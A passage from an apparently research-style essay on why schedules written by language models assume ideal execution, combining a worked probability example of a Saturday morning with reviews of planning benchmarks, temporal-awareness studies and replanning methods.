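The simplest explanation is that the model doesn't know the person's limits, in which case stating them should change the plan. In *More details, less variability?* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues had a mother ask GPT-4 for a month of training for her 15-year-old son, four times with a short request and four times with a detailed one. Eleven experts scored the plans without knowing which request had produced each. Plans from the detailed request averaged 16.8 out of 20, compared with 14.8 for the short one. They scored higher on safety and feasibility, but not significantly higher on effectiveness.

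This shows that a more detailed request helps, but not that a model will stay within a stated limit. The detailed request described the boy as healthy but didn't mention that he had no training experience, which affects how hard he should start. It also asked for rest days and a particular structure, which may explain some of the improvement.

*Evaluation of AI-generated exercise prescriptions for diverse cardiac conditions in rehabilitation* assessed 30-day exercise programmes that DeepSeek wrote for five invented heart patients. Expert reviewers found the starting intensity generally conservative and nothing clearly unsafe. The study had no comparison plans for the same patients without a diagnosis, so it can't show how much the stated condition changed the plans. There are also published exercise guidelines for heart conditions, but not for a complaint like "I get tired easily".

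A second possibility is that models treat a fuller plan as more helpful. *More is More* (2024) found that older models often solved problems by adding something when they could have removed something. Asked to even up two towers of Lego bricks, most added a brick to the shorter tower. But some models tended to shorten text when improving summaries, so the habit depends on the task. Nobody seems to have tested it on schedules. A form like PlanGlow's could also lead to a full plan without this habit, because if the form gives the model only the available hours, nothing in it indicates that some should be left empty.

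Trip+ provides the best evidence for a third explanation, that models have information about a person's limits but fail to apply it. The agents had each traveller's pace and rest needs, yet even the strongest planner scored 0.39 on comfort and pace. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they required agents to satisfy the user's explicit requirements first and to use the profile for personalisation. The agents also had no access to the scoring thresholds, so a model could have scheduled four attractions for a relaxed day and lost half the marks for it. Running the same trips with and without the profiles would show whether the profiles affected the plans.

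For an ordinary Saturday, missing information is probably the bigger problem, because few people with a bad back mention it when asking for a cleaning schedule. But the Trip+ results suggest that mentioning it may not be enough, particularly when the request includes a long list of tasks.

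## Schedules that assume nothing goes wrong

A schedule with accurate durations, a workable order and a manageable load can still fail on most days. This happens when it assumes ideal execution, meaning that every task starts on time, takes its planned length and succeeds at the first attempt. Better duration estimates don't remove the problem, because even if sixty minutes is the correct typical time for cooking lunch, the cook will need longer about half the time.

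### The odds of a punctual Saturday

The Saturday morning from the first section has five tasks, with slots of 30, 45, 30, 15 and 60 minutes, and guests arriving at noon. Suppose the model's estimates are as good as they can be, so each slot is the median time for its task, which takes less time on half of all Saturdays and more on the other half. Suppose also that the task times vary independently and follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This shape suits household tasks because a 30-minute job can finish at most 30 minutes early but can run over by any amount.

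The standard deviation of the logarithm determines how much the times vary. The value here, 0.4, is only an illustration. With this value, a 30-minute job takes between 20 and 45 minutes about two-thirds of the time.

Each task has a 50% chance of staying within its slot, so the chance that all five do is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

The guests only need the five tasks to take at most 180 minutes in total. Some can overrun their slots, because time saved in the kitchen can go to the shopping. A sum of lognormal times has no simple exact formula, so the calculation uses a standard approximation that treats the total as lognormal too, with the correct average and standard deviation.

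| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 180 × e^(0.4² ÷ 2) | 195 minutes |
| Standard deviation of the total | √(7,650 × e^0.16 × (e^0.16 − 1)) | 39.5 minutes |
| Standard deviation of its logarithm | √ln(1 + 39.5² ÷ 195²) | 0.20 |
| Median total | 195 × e^(−0.20² ÷ 2) | 191 minutes |
| Chance of finishing by 12:00 | Φ(ln(180 ÷ 191) ÷ 0.20) = Φ(−0.30) | 38% |
| Time that is enough on 80% of mornings | 191 × e^(0.84 × 0.20) | 226 minutes |

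The 7,650 is the sum of the squared slot lengths, and Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

Lunch is therefore ready by noon on only 38% of Saturdays. For an 80% chance of being ready on time, the person needs to allow 226 minutes, 46 more than the planned 180, and start at 8:14. A 95% chance requires about 86 extra minutes. In the first section, the guests waited half an hour partly because the schedule's durations were wrong. Even with the correct durations used here, they would wait at least that long on about a third of Saturdays.

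The 38% is below 50% because overruns tend to be larger than time savings. The medians add up to 180 minutes, but the average total is 195.

Real mornings may vary more than this. The accuracy figures for software estimates from The Shape of Code imply a value nearer 0.7, which would raise the slack needed for an 80% chance to almost two hours. However, those figures include poor estimates as well as bad luck. The calculation also assumes that every task succeeds the first time. If each task had a 5% chance of needing a second attempt, perhaps because the shop has run out of eggs, at least one task would have to be repeated on about 23% of Saturdays.

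### Shared delays and fixed appointments

Delays often have a common cause. After a bad night the person may be slow at everything, and a sick child interrupts both the cooking and the cleaning. The table shows what happens as the logarithms of the five task times become more correlated.

| Correlation between tasks | All five within their slots | Lunch ready by 12:00 | Slack for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
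| 0 (independent) | 3% | 38% | 46 minutes |
| 0.5 | 17% | 46% | 62 minutes |
| 1 (one cause affects everything equally) | 50% | 50% | 72 minutes |

When the same causes affect every task, a punctual morning is more likely, because on a good day every task goes well. But the bad days are also worse, because a quick task no longer makes up for a slow one, so the person needs more slack.

Fixed appointments can make a plan more likely to run late. Suppose a friend is bringing the fish at 11:00, so cooking can't start earlier. If the first four tasks finish by 10:40, the cooking still has to wait until 11:00, but if the tasks finish at 11:20, it starts 20 minutes late. With independent delays, the chance of lunch by noon falls from 38% to about 30%.

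A small delay can also make someone miss an appointment entirely. If a courier collects the parcel at 11:00 sharp and the 15-minute slot is for packing it, the person misses the courier on about 60% of Saturdays, often by only a few minutes. Slack between cooking and the guests' arrival wouldn't help, because it comes after the pickup.

Where the slack falls therefore matters as well as how much there is. *Robust Parallel Machine Scheduling* (2025), which concerns industrial jobs, distinguishes two kinds of slack. Free slack is the gap directly after a job, so the job can overrun by that much without delaying the next one. Total slack is how far a job can slip before the whole schedule misses its deadline. With 46 spare minutes just before noon, every task has 46 minutes of total slack, but only the cooking has any free slack.

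Two of the measures in that paper are based on the idea that a schedule is more robust when slack is spread more evenly across jobs. But if some jobs vary much more than others, equal slack protects the variable ones less. Dividing the 46 minutes equally adds about nine minutes to each slot, which gives the parcel an 88% chance of staying within its slot and lunch only 64%. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (2026) found a similar problem in hospitals, where longer buffers for every operation made the operations harder to fit into the available rooms. Its method matched each buffer to how much the length of that type of surgery varies, which reduced the number of delayed surgeries from 7.9 under planners' usual rules of thumb to 0.1. Hospitals have records of how long past operations took, but few people have records of how long their lunches take.

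### What happens to people's own plans

The Saturday calculation uses invented numbers, but a planner app has recorded how real schedules turn out. *How do people plan digitally* (Halder, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) followed 24,265 tasks that 957 new users entered into the app, Structured, over six weeks.

| What happened to the task | Share |
|---|---|
| Completed without rescheduling | 26.4% |
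| Completed after at least one rescheduling | 23.1% |
| Abandoned | 32.0% |
| Still open when the study ended | 18.5% |

Users marked 77.6% of timed tasks complete later than they had intended, typically by an hour. This share must refer only to finished tasks, because users completed only about half of all timed tasks. They were slightly less likely to complete longer tasks. Among tasks with a duration estimate, the median was 30 minutes for completed tasks and 45 for abandoned ones.

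Chance alone would make many tasks late. In the Saturday example, where each delay carries over to the next task, an average of 57% of the five tasks would finish late, even though every slot matches the task's correct median duration. The app's 77.6% is well above that, so users may also have started late or planned slots that were too short.

Users may also have been slow to tick things off. The app records when someone marks a task complete, which can be long after they finish it. The average lag was 3.9 hours, much longer than the typical lag of an hour, which could be because some people ticked off the whole day's tasks in the evening. Finished tasks that are never ticked off are counted as abandoned. The rescheduling figures are uncertain too, because the app moves recurring items forward automatically. One task was rescheduled 1,105 times, which is very unlikely to be the result of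 one person changing their mind. The automatic moves could also make the 26.4% figure too low.

The users had also just downloaded a planner and volunteered for a study, so they may not resemble people in general. Three of the six authors work for the company that makes the app, though the results don't make it look very good. The main limitation here is that the study didn't examine schedules written by language models. It suggests that people rarely carry out a plan exactly as written, and anyone following a model's schedule would face the same kind of day.

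### Do models leave out slack and fallbacks?

Users have complained that ChatGPT's plans assume nothing will go wrong. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, interviewed 14 people while they planned something with ChatGPT, such as a weekly fitness routine, a birthday party or two weeks in Japan. They concluded that the plans were often "generic or idealized". With its encouraging tone and focus on success, ChatGPT tended to leave out possible setbacks. They recommend that such systems simulate obstacles, point out where plans commonly fail and suggest contingency plans.

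Two participants described problems similar to those of a daily schedule. One asked for a "realistic weekly schedule" with study, fitness, rest and side projects, and found the result "not real-life enough". Another was due to arrive at night on a trip to Yellowstone, but ChatGPT planned the arrival as if it were daytime. More slack wouldn't have fixed the second problem, because the plan was based on the wrong time of day.

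The interviews are weak evidence about slack. Most of the plans covered weeks or months, nobody carried one out during the study, and the researchers didn't count spare minutes. They had also turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which probably made the plans more generic than those a regular user would get.

Only one published figure seems to come close to measuring the slack in schedules made by models. *TP-RAG* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had models plan sightseeing trips of three to five days in Chinese cities and calculated a "Time Buffer Ratio", the share of the plan that falls between attractions. With a plain request, it was 22% for GPT-4o, 23% for DeepSeek-R1, 24% for Llama 3.3 and 25% for Qwen2.5. Planned visits were only 3% to 7% shorter than expected, so the models hadn't made this room by cutting visits short.

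These plans list only attractions, so meals and travel have to fit into the gaps. In a nine-hour day, 22% is about two hours, and an hour for lunch and three 20-minute journeys would use all of it. Ni and colleagues give no figure for plans made by people, so we can't tell whether the models left less time than a human planner would. Nobody appears to have counted the slack that remains after meals and travel, in travel plans or in household schedules.

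A count would also need to separate slack from rest. Chen and colleagues require a rest period for relaxed travellers. A delay can use up that period, but then the traveller doesn't get the rest, and someone with a bad back may need that time to lie down.

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing slack directly. It generates planning problems of more than 30 types, including personal schedules, from a list of possible requirements. One requirement is buffer time for things like preparation, travel or rest, with a note that schedules "should not be packed edge to edge" and that the minimum buffer should be explicit. Two harder requirements are that the plan survive small delays and that it include backups for common problems such as bad weather or someone's absence.

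However, each problem's request states only a few requirements from the list. The test therefore shows whether a model includes buffers when told to, but not whether it would do so unprompted. GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 63% of the 467 problems at its highest reasoning setting, but the paper doesn't report a separate score for buffers. A model can also easily treat a required ten-minute gap as one more fixed duration. The plan passes if it includes the gap, whether or not ten minutes would be enough on a real day.

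The belief that models leave out slack and fallbacks is therefore plausible but largely unmeasured. To settle much of the question, researchers could give models several hundred ordinary task lists, some that fill the available time and some that leave room, and count the unassigned minutes and the instructions for what to do if something runs late. They could also have people plan the same lists, which would provide the missing human comparison.

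### Why models might plan for ideal execution

The timetable format may partly explain why these schedules lack fallback plans. Each row has one start time, so there is no obvious place for "if you get home after 10:30, leave the parcel until Monday". Covering every possibility would be impractical, since five tasks that can each run on time or late give 32 combinations, but a chatbot could easily add one such sentence below the table. The format is a weaker explanation for the lack of spare time, which a chatbot could include as a row of its own.

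The request probably matters more. Someone who lists five tasks, starts at nine and has guests at noon has asked for 180 minutes of work in 180 minutes. A model can't add slack without starting earlier, shortening a task or leaving something out. If it dropped the bathroom and the parcel, the chance of lunch being ready by noon would rise from 38% to about 83%, but the person might well think it hadn't done what they asked.

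People also tend to ask for a plan rather than a forecast. The first of three prompt templates that Wang and Liu gave participants included the request "provide me with a [topic] plan", and none of the three included a question about what might go wrong. A time in a plan can be a goal, a best case or a prediction, and a model has to infer which one the user wants. Researchers could test whether the type of request matters by asking a model for a timetable in one conversation and for the chance of finishing the same tasks by noon in another. If the model gave the timetable a 40% chance of success, it would be able to estimate the risk of delay but would not account for it when planning.

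Models may also learn to plan for a world without surprises because tests reward it. The tests covered earlier mostly check a plan against fixed opening hours and travel times. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by instructing models to start each activity exactly when the previous one ends and to keep the day "reasonably tight". Travel times within a city may differ by at most five minutes from the figure a tool returns, and the instructions tell the model to "completely trust the query results". A model that allowed 50 minutes for a taxi ride the tool lists as 30, in case of heavy traffic, would break the rules.

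DeepPlanning allows some slack, as long as the model labels it. The instructions require 30 to 45 minutes after a flight for leaving the plane and collecting luggage, and they allow short breaks between activities. *TripScore* (2025) also rewards a moderate pace with reasonable buffers for transitions and rest, although it discourages "unproductive daytime gaps". But these rules only check whether a buffer is present, and nothing happens during the planned day that could use it up.

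Some tests do include delays. *PlanU* (2025) added random delays to 45 travel tasks, and a delay could make later parts of the trip impossible. Flights had about an 81% chance of being on time, and trains had a 2% chance of being delayed. In a test like this, a plan with a tight connection can lose points that it would keep in a test without delays.

Tests could cause the problem only if they influenced how companies train their models. Zhao and colleagues show that such influence is possible. They trained a Qwen model on 300 of their problems, and its share of fully correct plans on TravelPlanner rose from 29% to 47%. They prefer problems with one clearly best solution, because looser problems seemed to give a less useful training signal. If the goal is to finish in the shortest time, any slack beyond the required minimum makes the answer worse. But the researchers didn't measure whether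 the trained model left less slack in ordinary schedules, so this explanation remains conjecture.

When a user asks a model to plan a packed Saturday, the request alone is enough to explain why the schedule has no slack. The other causes matter more when there is time to spare. If the user lists two hours of tasks for a free afternoon and the model still schedules them back to back, or fills the remaining time with extra suggestions, the request can't be the whole reason.

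### Is an optimistic plan useful anyway?

Some people may want a slightly too ambitious plan because a tight schedule can get them moving. Someone who aims to finish by noon and finishes at 12:30 may still have done more than they would have with a looser plan. If the plan includes slack, then on a good day the person is ready early and could have slept longer. They might also slow down to fill the extra time, and then the slack wouldn't protect them from later delays.

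The Structured data offer some support for setting times. Halder and colleagues suggest that people treat a planned time more as an "aspiration" than as a prediction. Users abandoned 31.5% of tasks with a set time, compared with 61.8% of those planned only for a particular day. But only 416 tasks were planned for a day without a set time, and people may give a set time mainly to tasks they already intend to do. The comparison also covers only whether a task had a set time, so it gives no reason to think that a time someone is likely to miss works better than one they can keep. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign tight or generous slots to the same chores and record when people finished.

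Some of Wang and Liu's participants found their plans motivating. One said that dividing big goals into small tasks gave "a sense of control", but that very detailed plans caused anxiety. Another would have found ChatGPT more believable with fewer compliments. A plan could be encouraging without optimistic time estimates.

The harm an optimistic time does depends largely on who relies on it. If the person wants the bathroom clean by 10:45 and it takes until 11:00, nobody else needs to know. The guests, however, will plan their own day around lunch at noon. The person can aim for an ambitious time and give the guests a safer one, but only if they know that the two are different. A timetable that ends with "12:00, guests arrive" doesn't show that the plan will fail on most Saturdays. When it fails, the person may conclude that they were too slow, much as people with ADHD described blaming themselves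 when a planning tool stopped working for them.

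## Revising the plan once the day departs from it

Suppose that on the Saturday from the first section, the person finishes with the groceries at 10:35 instead of 10:15. The guests arrive in 85 minutes, but the bathroom (30 minutes), the parcel (15) and lunch (60) take 105. Lunch leaves 25 minutes, which is enough for the parcel but not the bathroom.

An assistant that helps with this has to complete five steps.

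| Step | On this Saturday |
|---|---|
| Learn what happened | The groceries ended at 10:35 |
| Notice that it matters | The remaining tasks need 20 minutes more than the person has |
| Decide whether to act | Lunch will probably be late unless something changes |
| Change the plan | Drop the bathroom, post the parcel, then cook |
| Confirm with the person | Ask whether they would rather have a clean bathroom than a posted parcel |

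The arithmetic is easy for a current model, but a chat assistant usually fails at the first step, which is detecting the delay. It writes the timetable before nine and does nothing more until another message arrives. If nobody reports the delay, the person may move on to the next task and clean the bathroom until 11:05. That leaves 55 minutes for an hour of cooking, and no time for the parcel.

Asking "What's next?" at 10:35 may not help either, because the next item on the list is still the bathroom. The model needs to be told the time and that the grocery trip has only just ended, for example with "Back from the shop, it's 10:35."

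### Learning what happened

People don't always answer when an assistant asks how the day is going. PITCH, the planning agent that Abbas and colleagues tested on graduate students, started its morning and evening conversations at times the students had chosen. Over 336 conversations, the students ignored the agent on an average of 24.0% of turns (20.5% in the morning and 27.4% in the evening). In 109 conversations, almost a third, they left the agent's last message unanswered. All of them had joined the study because they were interested in a productivity agent, so other people might answer less often.

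Students described what they had done in 29.9% of evening turns but only 6.8% of morning turns. An evening report can improve the next day's estimates, but it comes too late to replan most of the day it describes.

Five of the 12 students also sent updates between the scheduled conversations. One, who had listed eight tasks in the morning, wrote an hour later, "Finished 1.2.4, having lunch now". The agent congratulated the student and asked about the third task. Some people will therefore volunteer the information an assistant needs, but the other seven never did in two weeks.

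Silence is hard to interpret. Someone who hasn't replied by 10:35 may be on schedule, or may be late and carrying shopping bags. One student turned down a suggestion from PITCH with "No I am running late already". An assistant that assumes silence means everything is on time could be wrong on the mornings when the person most needs a new plan.

Connecting the model to a calendar doesn't solve this, because a calendar normally records when the grocery shopping was supposed to end rather than when it did. A to-do list with checkboxes helps more, but people may not tick a task off until hours after finishing it, as the data from the planner app Structured suggested.

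Agents can also lose track of the results of their own actions. *Words to World* (2026) tested agents that control devices in physical environments, where conditions can change without the model seeing it. Claude Opus 5 met every timing requirement on 10 of 15 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so on 8, though fifteen tasks are too few to rank the models. The agents often scheduled an action correctly, but the device was not in the required state when the time came. Similarly, an assistant that sets a 10:45 reminder to post a parcel may plan the rest of the day as if the parcel had been posted, without checking that it was.

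### Noticing that time has passed

If the person writes at 10:35 without mentioning the delay, the model has to allow for the possibility that its information about the morning is out of date. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar judgement with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 invented conversations in 76 settings, such as checking a restaurant's waiting time or an airline's baggage rules. In each conversation, the agent looks something up, and the user later asks a question that depends on the result. The agent can answer from that result or look again.

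Each conversation has three versions, with gaps before the last question that range from seconds to months depending on the setting. At least five people judged whether the agent should look again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. They scored 18 models, including GPT-4o and o3, as follows:

score = ½ × (share of "look again" cases where the model looked + share of "just answer" cases where it didn't)

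A model that always looks again gets every case of the first kind right and every case of the second kind wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps and less than 65% with them.

Timestamps made most models look things up more often, even when people thought it was unnecessary. Stating the elapsed time ("2 minutes passed") produced little or no further improvement, so the difficulty wasn't subtracting one time from another. Models also looked things up again more often in conversations with more turns, even when the time gaps were similar. This would work badly for a daily schedule, where a short exchange before nine may be followed by an hour and a half of silence.

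A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but made little difference to most of the other models. Further training worked best. Cheng and colleagues trained small open models on people's preferences, and the models' scores rose sharply in settings the training had not included.

These models are now old, and deciding whether to repeat a search is only a rough proxy for recognising that a chore ran late. In a household schedule, the equivalent of repeating the search would be asking "Have you finished the groceries?" before answering "What's next?".

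Regular updates on the remaining time can also change what a model does. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents running on GPT-5.1 negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. The agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they knew only the total time, and in 97 when each message also stated how many seconds were left.

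The agents could negotiate well. With a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, they reached a deal in at least 98% of cases. The timed negotiations without updates averaged about seven messages, which was enough for a deal under the message limit.

Even with the updates, two-thirds of the timed negotiations ended without a deal, and the updates worked better for some models than for others. Repeating the original time limit was less reliable, and telling agents to track the time themselves helped some models and hurt others. A Saturday morning moves far more slowly than these negotiations, but adding "85 minutes until the guests arrive" to a message is easy, and the model then doesn't have to work out the time left.

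Newer agents can check a clock, but not all of them use it to pace their work. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time, Astra stopped within 5% of it in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in only 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long. Fable may have known the time and stopped because it considered the work finished, but that would still be a failure for someone relying on an assistant to keep a morning on schedule.

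### Deciding whether to act

Many delays need no response. If the person had an hour free before lunch, a 20-minute overrun at the shop would only use up some of that hour. On the packed Saturday, the same overrun has consequences straight away.

With the previous section's assumptions about how much independent task times vary, the options at 10:35 compare as follows.

| Tasks before noon, in order | Planned time (min) | Chance that lunch is ready by 12:00 |
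|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, parcel, lunch | 105 | 17% |
| Bathroom, lunch | 90 | 38% |
| Parcel, lunch | 75 | 62% |
| Lunch | 60 | 81% |

The planned times leave room for the parcel, but keeping it raises the risk of a late lunch from 19% to 38%. An assistant that only checks whether the planned times add up to less than 85 minutes would miss this.

Acting early also keeps more options open. At 10:35, the person can still choose between the bathroom and the parcel. By 11:05, after cleaning the bathroom, lunch has only about a 41% chance of being ready on time, even if the person goes straight to the kitchen. An assistant should therefore raise the problem before the person starts a task they might have to give up. The end of the shopping trip is a better time to do this than the start of the cooking.

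### Replanning or repair

Automated methods are fairly good at fixing a problem once somebody reports it. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on trips from the TREK travel test in which a flight, hotel or attraction had become unavailable.

The first method replans. A language model reads the traveller's requirements, and a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints) builds a new itinerary without trying to keep the old one. The second method repairs the plan without a language model. It treats the trip as a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks, finds the step that fails and replaces the part of the plan around it. If that doesn't work, it replaces a larger part. In the third method, a language model edits the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items.

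The test had 500 trips with a single disruption. In 125 of them no valid plan remained, and the correct response was to recognise this. Another 200 trips had two or three disruptions at once, all of them fixable. For each method that uses a model, the table shows the result from the best of three models.

| Method | Disruptions | Success | Average changes | Original plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
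| Replanning with a solver | One | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Repair | One | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Direct editing by a model | One | 88.6% | 1.0 | 92% |
| Replanning with a solver | Several | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Repair | Several | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Direct editing by a model | Several | 75.5% | 2.2 | 87% |

Replanning and repair differed by one success in 500 on single disruptions. Replanning did slightly better when several disruptions happened at once, but the difference could be chance. Both methods fixed the same 167 of these trips, replanning alone fixed another 19, and repair alone fixed another 11. Twelve of the repair program's 22 failures came from reaching the five-minute time limit.

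The two methods differ much more clearly in how much they changed. On the 167 trips that both fixed, replanning made 9.1 changes on average and repair made 2.2. Yuan and colleagues counted changes only in successful revisions, which could have favoured a method that succeeded mainly on easy trips, but comparing the same trips removes that advantage.

The solver had no instruction to stay close to the original plan, so it did not favor the old hotel over a new one that also met the requirements. Replanning could be less disruptive if the solver looked for the valid plan with the fewest changes.

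Suppose the post office in the Saturday example opens at 11:00. A repair that keeps the tasks in their original order has to drop the parcel as well as the bathroom, because waiting for the post office would leave too little time to cook. A new plan could have the person cook from 10:35 to 11:35, then post the parcel and get home at 11:50. It also puts the important task first, so if the cooking runs over, they can leave the parcel until Monday. But lunch would have to stand for 25 minutes, which matters more for fried fish than for a stew.

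Yuan and colleagues gave every method a list of the disruptions, so they didn't test whether a system would detect them. The disruptions were also cancellations rather than delays. An airline announces a cancelled flight, but nobody announces that a slow queue at the till is gradually becoming a problem.

Even when the problem was spelled out, older models often changed the plan without making it work. *TripTide* (Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 trips, each with a disruption such as a closed restaurant or an exhausted traveller. The table shows how often two models made a meaningful change and how often the revised plan passed every check.

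| Trip length | GPT-4o: responded | GPT-4o: plan passed | Qwen2.5-7B: responded | Qwen2.5-7B: plan passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 89.5% | 29.4% | 97.7% | 30.0% |
| 5 days | 81.8% | 42.0% | 82.0% | 29.1% |
| 7 days | 79.8% | 32.5% | 88.7% | 16.3% |

Karmakar and colleagues conclude that models handle disruptions less well as trips get longer. GPT-4o did respond less often on longer trips, but its plans passed most often on five-day trips, and Qwen responded more often on seven-day trips than on five-day ones. A much more consistent finding is that models responded more often than they produced valid plans. A third model, Phi-4 mini, responded to every disruption on the seven-day trips, but only 3.1% of its revised plans passed.

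Three experts who reviewed 100 of the revised trips found that models didn't always carry a change through to later activities. A model might tell the traveller to leave earlier but keep the old times for everything that followed. In another case, darkness had ruled out an evening garden tour, and the model replaced it with a zoo visit at 19:30. The reviewers also saw sensible revisions, such as lighter activities after a long drive.

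In a household timetable, a model making the first kind of error would move the parcel to 10:35 but still list the bathroom from 10:15 to 10:45. Someone in a hurry may read only the next row and miss the contradiction. A model should therefore recheck every remaining row after changing even one.

### Choosing what to give up

At 10:35, the three remaining tasks can't all fit at their planned lengths. The model should tell the person this instead of quietly cutting the cooking to 40 minutes. How often Yuan and colleagues' 125 impossible cases were recognised depended heavily on the model. The solver method recognised all of them when Gemini 3.8 Flash read the requirements, but only 68% when DeepSeek V4 Flash did. Direct editing recognised all of them with either of those models, but only 48% with Qwen 3.8 Flash. These cases all involved a required hotel, so they don't show how well a model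 would spot an overfull morning.

New requests can make the choice harder. At 10:35, the person might add that they would like to pick up flowers if possible. The noon deadline should take priority, but a model may give too much weight to the latest message. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 134 trips. After the models had planned within a budget, the traveller added an optional preference, such as eating at highly rated restaurants, that could not be met within that budget. GPT-4o broke the budget in 59% of cases and Llama in 61.9%.

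Oh and colleagues take this as evidence that the models wrongly favour new preferences, but the optional preference may account for only a small part of the failures. When the models received all the requirements at once on a separate set of 120 trips, GPT-4o still exceeded the budget in 48% of cases and Llama in 56%. The budgets in the conflicting trips were also deliberately tight.

The order of the requirements had a clearer effect. When the budget came in the last message, GPT-4o kept to it in 63% of cases, compared with 47% when the last message added another requirement, such as a room type. For Llama, the figures were 67% and 45%. Someone revising a schedule could end each message with the most important constraint, as in "Can I fit in flowers? Lunch still has to be ready at noon." Neither model is current, so the effect may be smaller in newer ones.

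The person should usually make the final choice, because they have information the model lacks. They may care more about the bathroom than the parcel, or be happy to spend ten minutes on the sink and leave the rest. They may also know that these guests are always late. Travellers in TripTide have one of two attitudes to change, and half want changes only to the disrupted part of the plan. Most people don't fit neatly into either group, and someone who is relaxed about housework may be strict about mealtimes.

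Asking can also reveal constraints the person never mentioned. When students refused a suggestion from PITCH, they explained their situation 39% of the time. An assistant could use such an explanation straight away and remember it for the next plan.

### Leaving flexible time open

Another approach is to schedule less in advance, so that there is less to revise. *CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026) uses this approach to simulate 3,000 residents of Tokyo with GPT-5.4-mini. The schedule for each simulated day starts with fixed commitments such as work and sleep, then adds meals and hygiene. The remaining blocks stay open until they begin, when the model chooses an intention, such as running errands near the station, and an expected duration. During the block, the model can continue, change, finish or replace that intention.

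For the Saturday, this would mean setting fixed times for the cooking (11:00) and the guests (noon), and getting the groceries first because lunch depends on them. The bathroom and the parcel would go on a list of things to do if there is time. When the person gets home late from shopping at 10:35, the plan still works, and they choose something from the list that fits in the 25 minutes before cooking.

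The simulated residents divided their time much as respondents to a Japanese national survey did, and GPT-5 judged their routines more human-like than those from competing simulations. But CityReal also includes memory, money and a separate step that adjusts behaviour to match real data, so Bougie and colleagues' comparisons don't isolate the effect of leaving blocks open. A method that realistically simulates how people spend their days also won't necessarily help them.

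The approach has drawbacks for a real person. A flexible task can still have a deadline, and someone who leaves a parcel for later may find the post office closed. The planner would need to record the latest time each task can be done and check in advance that everything essential fits. Some people may also be more likely to do a task if it has a set time, and there was a hint of this in the Structured data. The person also has to decide what to do in every open block, which can be hard for someone who struggles to start or switch tasks.

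### The costs of revising a plan

A check-in at the end of each task would keep an assistant well informed about the morning, but it would also interrupt the person five times. If people ignored each check-in independently 24% of the time, the average rate for PITCH, about 75% of mornings would include at least one unanswered check-in. People might well ignore a larger share if they were asked more often.

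Even two conversations a day were sometimes too many for PITCH's users. One student told the agent they were in the middle of a class, and also asked it, "Can I please go start my work now?" The agent could also be slow to drop a subject, as when it kept returning to focused work with a student who was ill and proposed a distraction-free period for later. Students refused more often when the agent pursued a different specific goal each day (3.7% of turns) than when its goal stayed general (1.2%).

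For the Saturday, one question at about 10:15, when the groceries should be finished, would probably be more useful than the other four combined. The person still has choices to make then, and the answer affects whether lunch is on time. A question after tidying the kitchen would reveal less because the long, uncertain shopping trip is still ahead.

Whenever the plan changes, the person has to read the new version and remember which times still apply, and anyone else involved may have to adjust. Yuan and colleagues count every changed item equally, even though moving lunch affects all the guests and postponing the bathroom chore until the afternoon affects nobody else. A household assistant would need to weigh changes by their consequences. It could also ignore small delays until they threaten something important, so the person doesn't get a new timetable every ten minutes.

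Software can avoid interruptions by making changes automatically, as Structured does when it moves recurring tasks forward. This is convenient for watering the plants, but it can hide that a task never gets done. Abbas and colleagues describe an older compromise, Horvitz's Lookout, which inferred possible calendar events from a user's email but always let the user confirm or correct them. The same approach would suit a delayed morning, because the assistant could prepare the revised plan without being asked and the person would only have to accept it.

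An assistant could also use sensor data to learn about delays without asking. A phone's location would show that the person was still at the shop at 10:30. It would be much less useful at home, where the phone stays in the same place whether its owner is scrubbing the bath or drinking coffee. Tracking housework would require more intrusive equipment, such as the 39 sensors in the single home that Doctorarastoo and colleagues studied. Location records can also reveal visits to doctors, friends and places of worship, which is a lot of privacy to give up to keep lunch on time. A short message from the shop would give the assistant the same information, provided the person remembers to send it while running late.

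## Methods for producing more realistic schedules

A more realistic schedule would need less revision during the day. The methods for producing one address different errors, so a planner may need several of them.

### Using a person's own times

The simplest way to deal with poor duration estimates is to use recorded times where they exist and ask the model to estimate only the other tasks. If a person's last five grocery trips took 50, 55, 60, 65 and 90 minutes, the planner can use the median, 60 minutes. It should put that time directly into the schedule instead of showing it to the model as an example, since examples from other projects didn't clearly improve Claude's software estimates.

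Past results help human forecasters too. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, report that large construction projects had smaller time and cost overruns when forecasters started from the outcomes of comparable projects. They caution that comparable projects are often hard to identify. This is less of a problem at home, where this week's shopping is much like last week's. In laboratory experiments, Handley, a psychologist at the University of Plymouth, found that people predicted how long a task would take more accurately if they had already done a substantial part of it.

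It's better to time a task than to remember how long it took. In *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation* (2019), Roy, Burns and Radzevick had 381 people listen to a song and a news report and fill in a questionnaire, without telling them they would later be asked about time. The questionnaire typically took four minutes, but a few minutes later the typical estimate was five.

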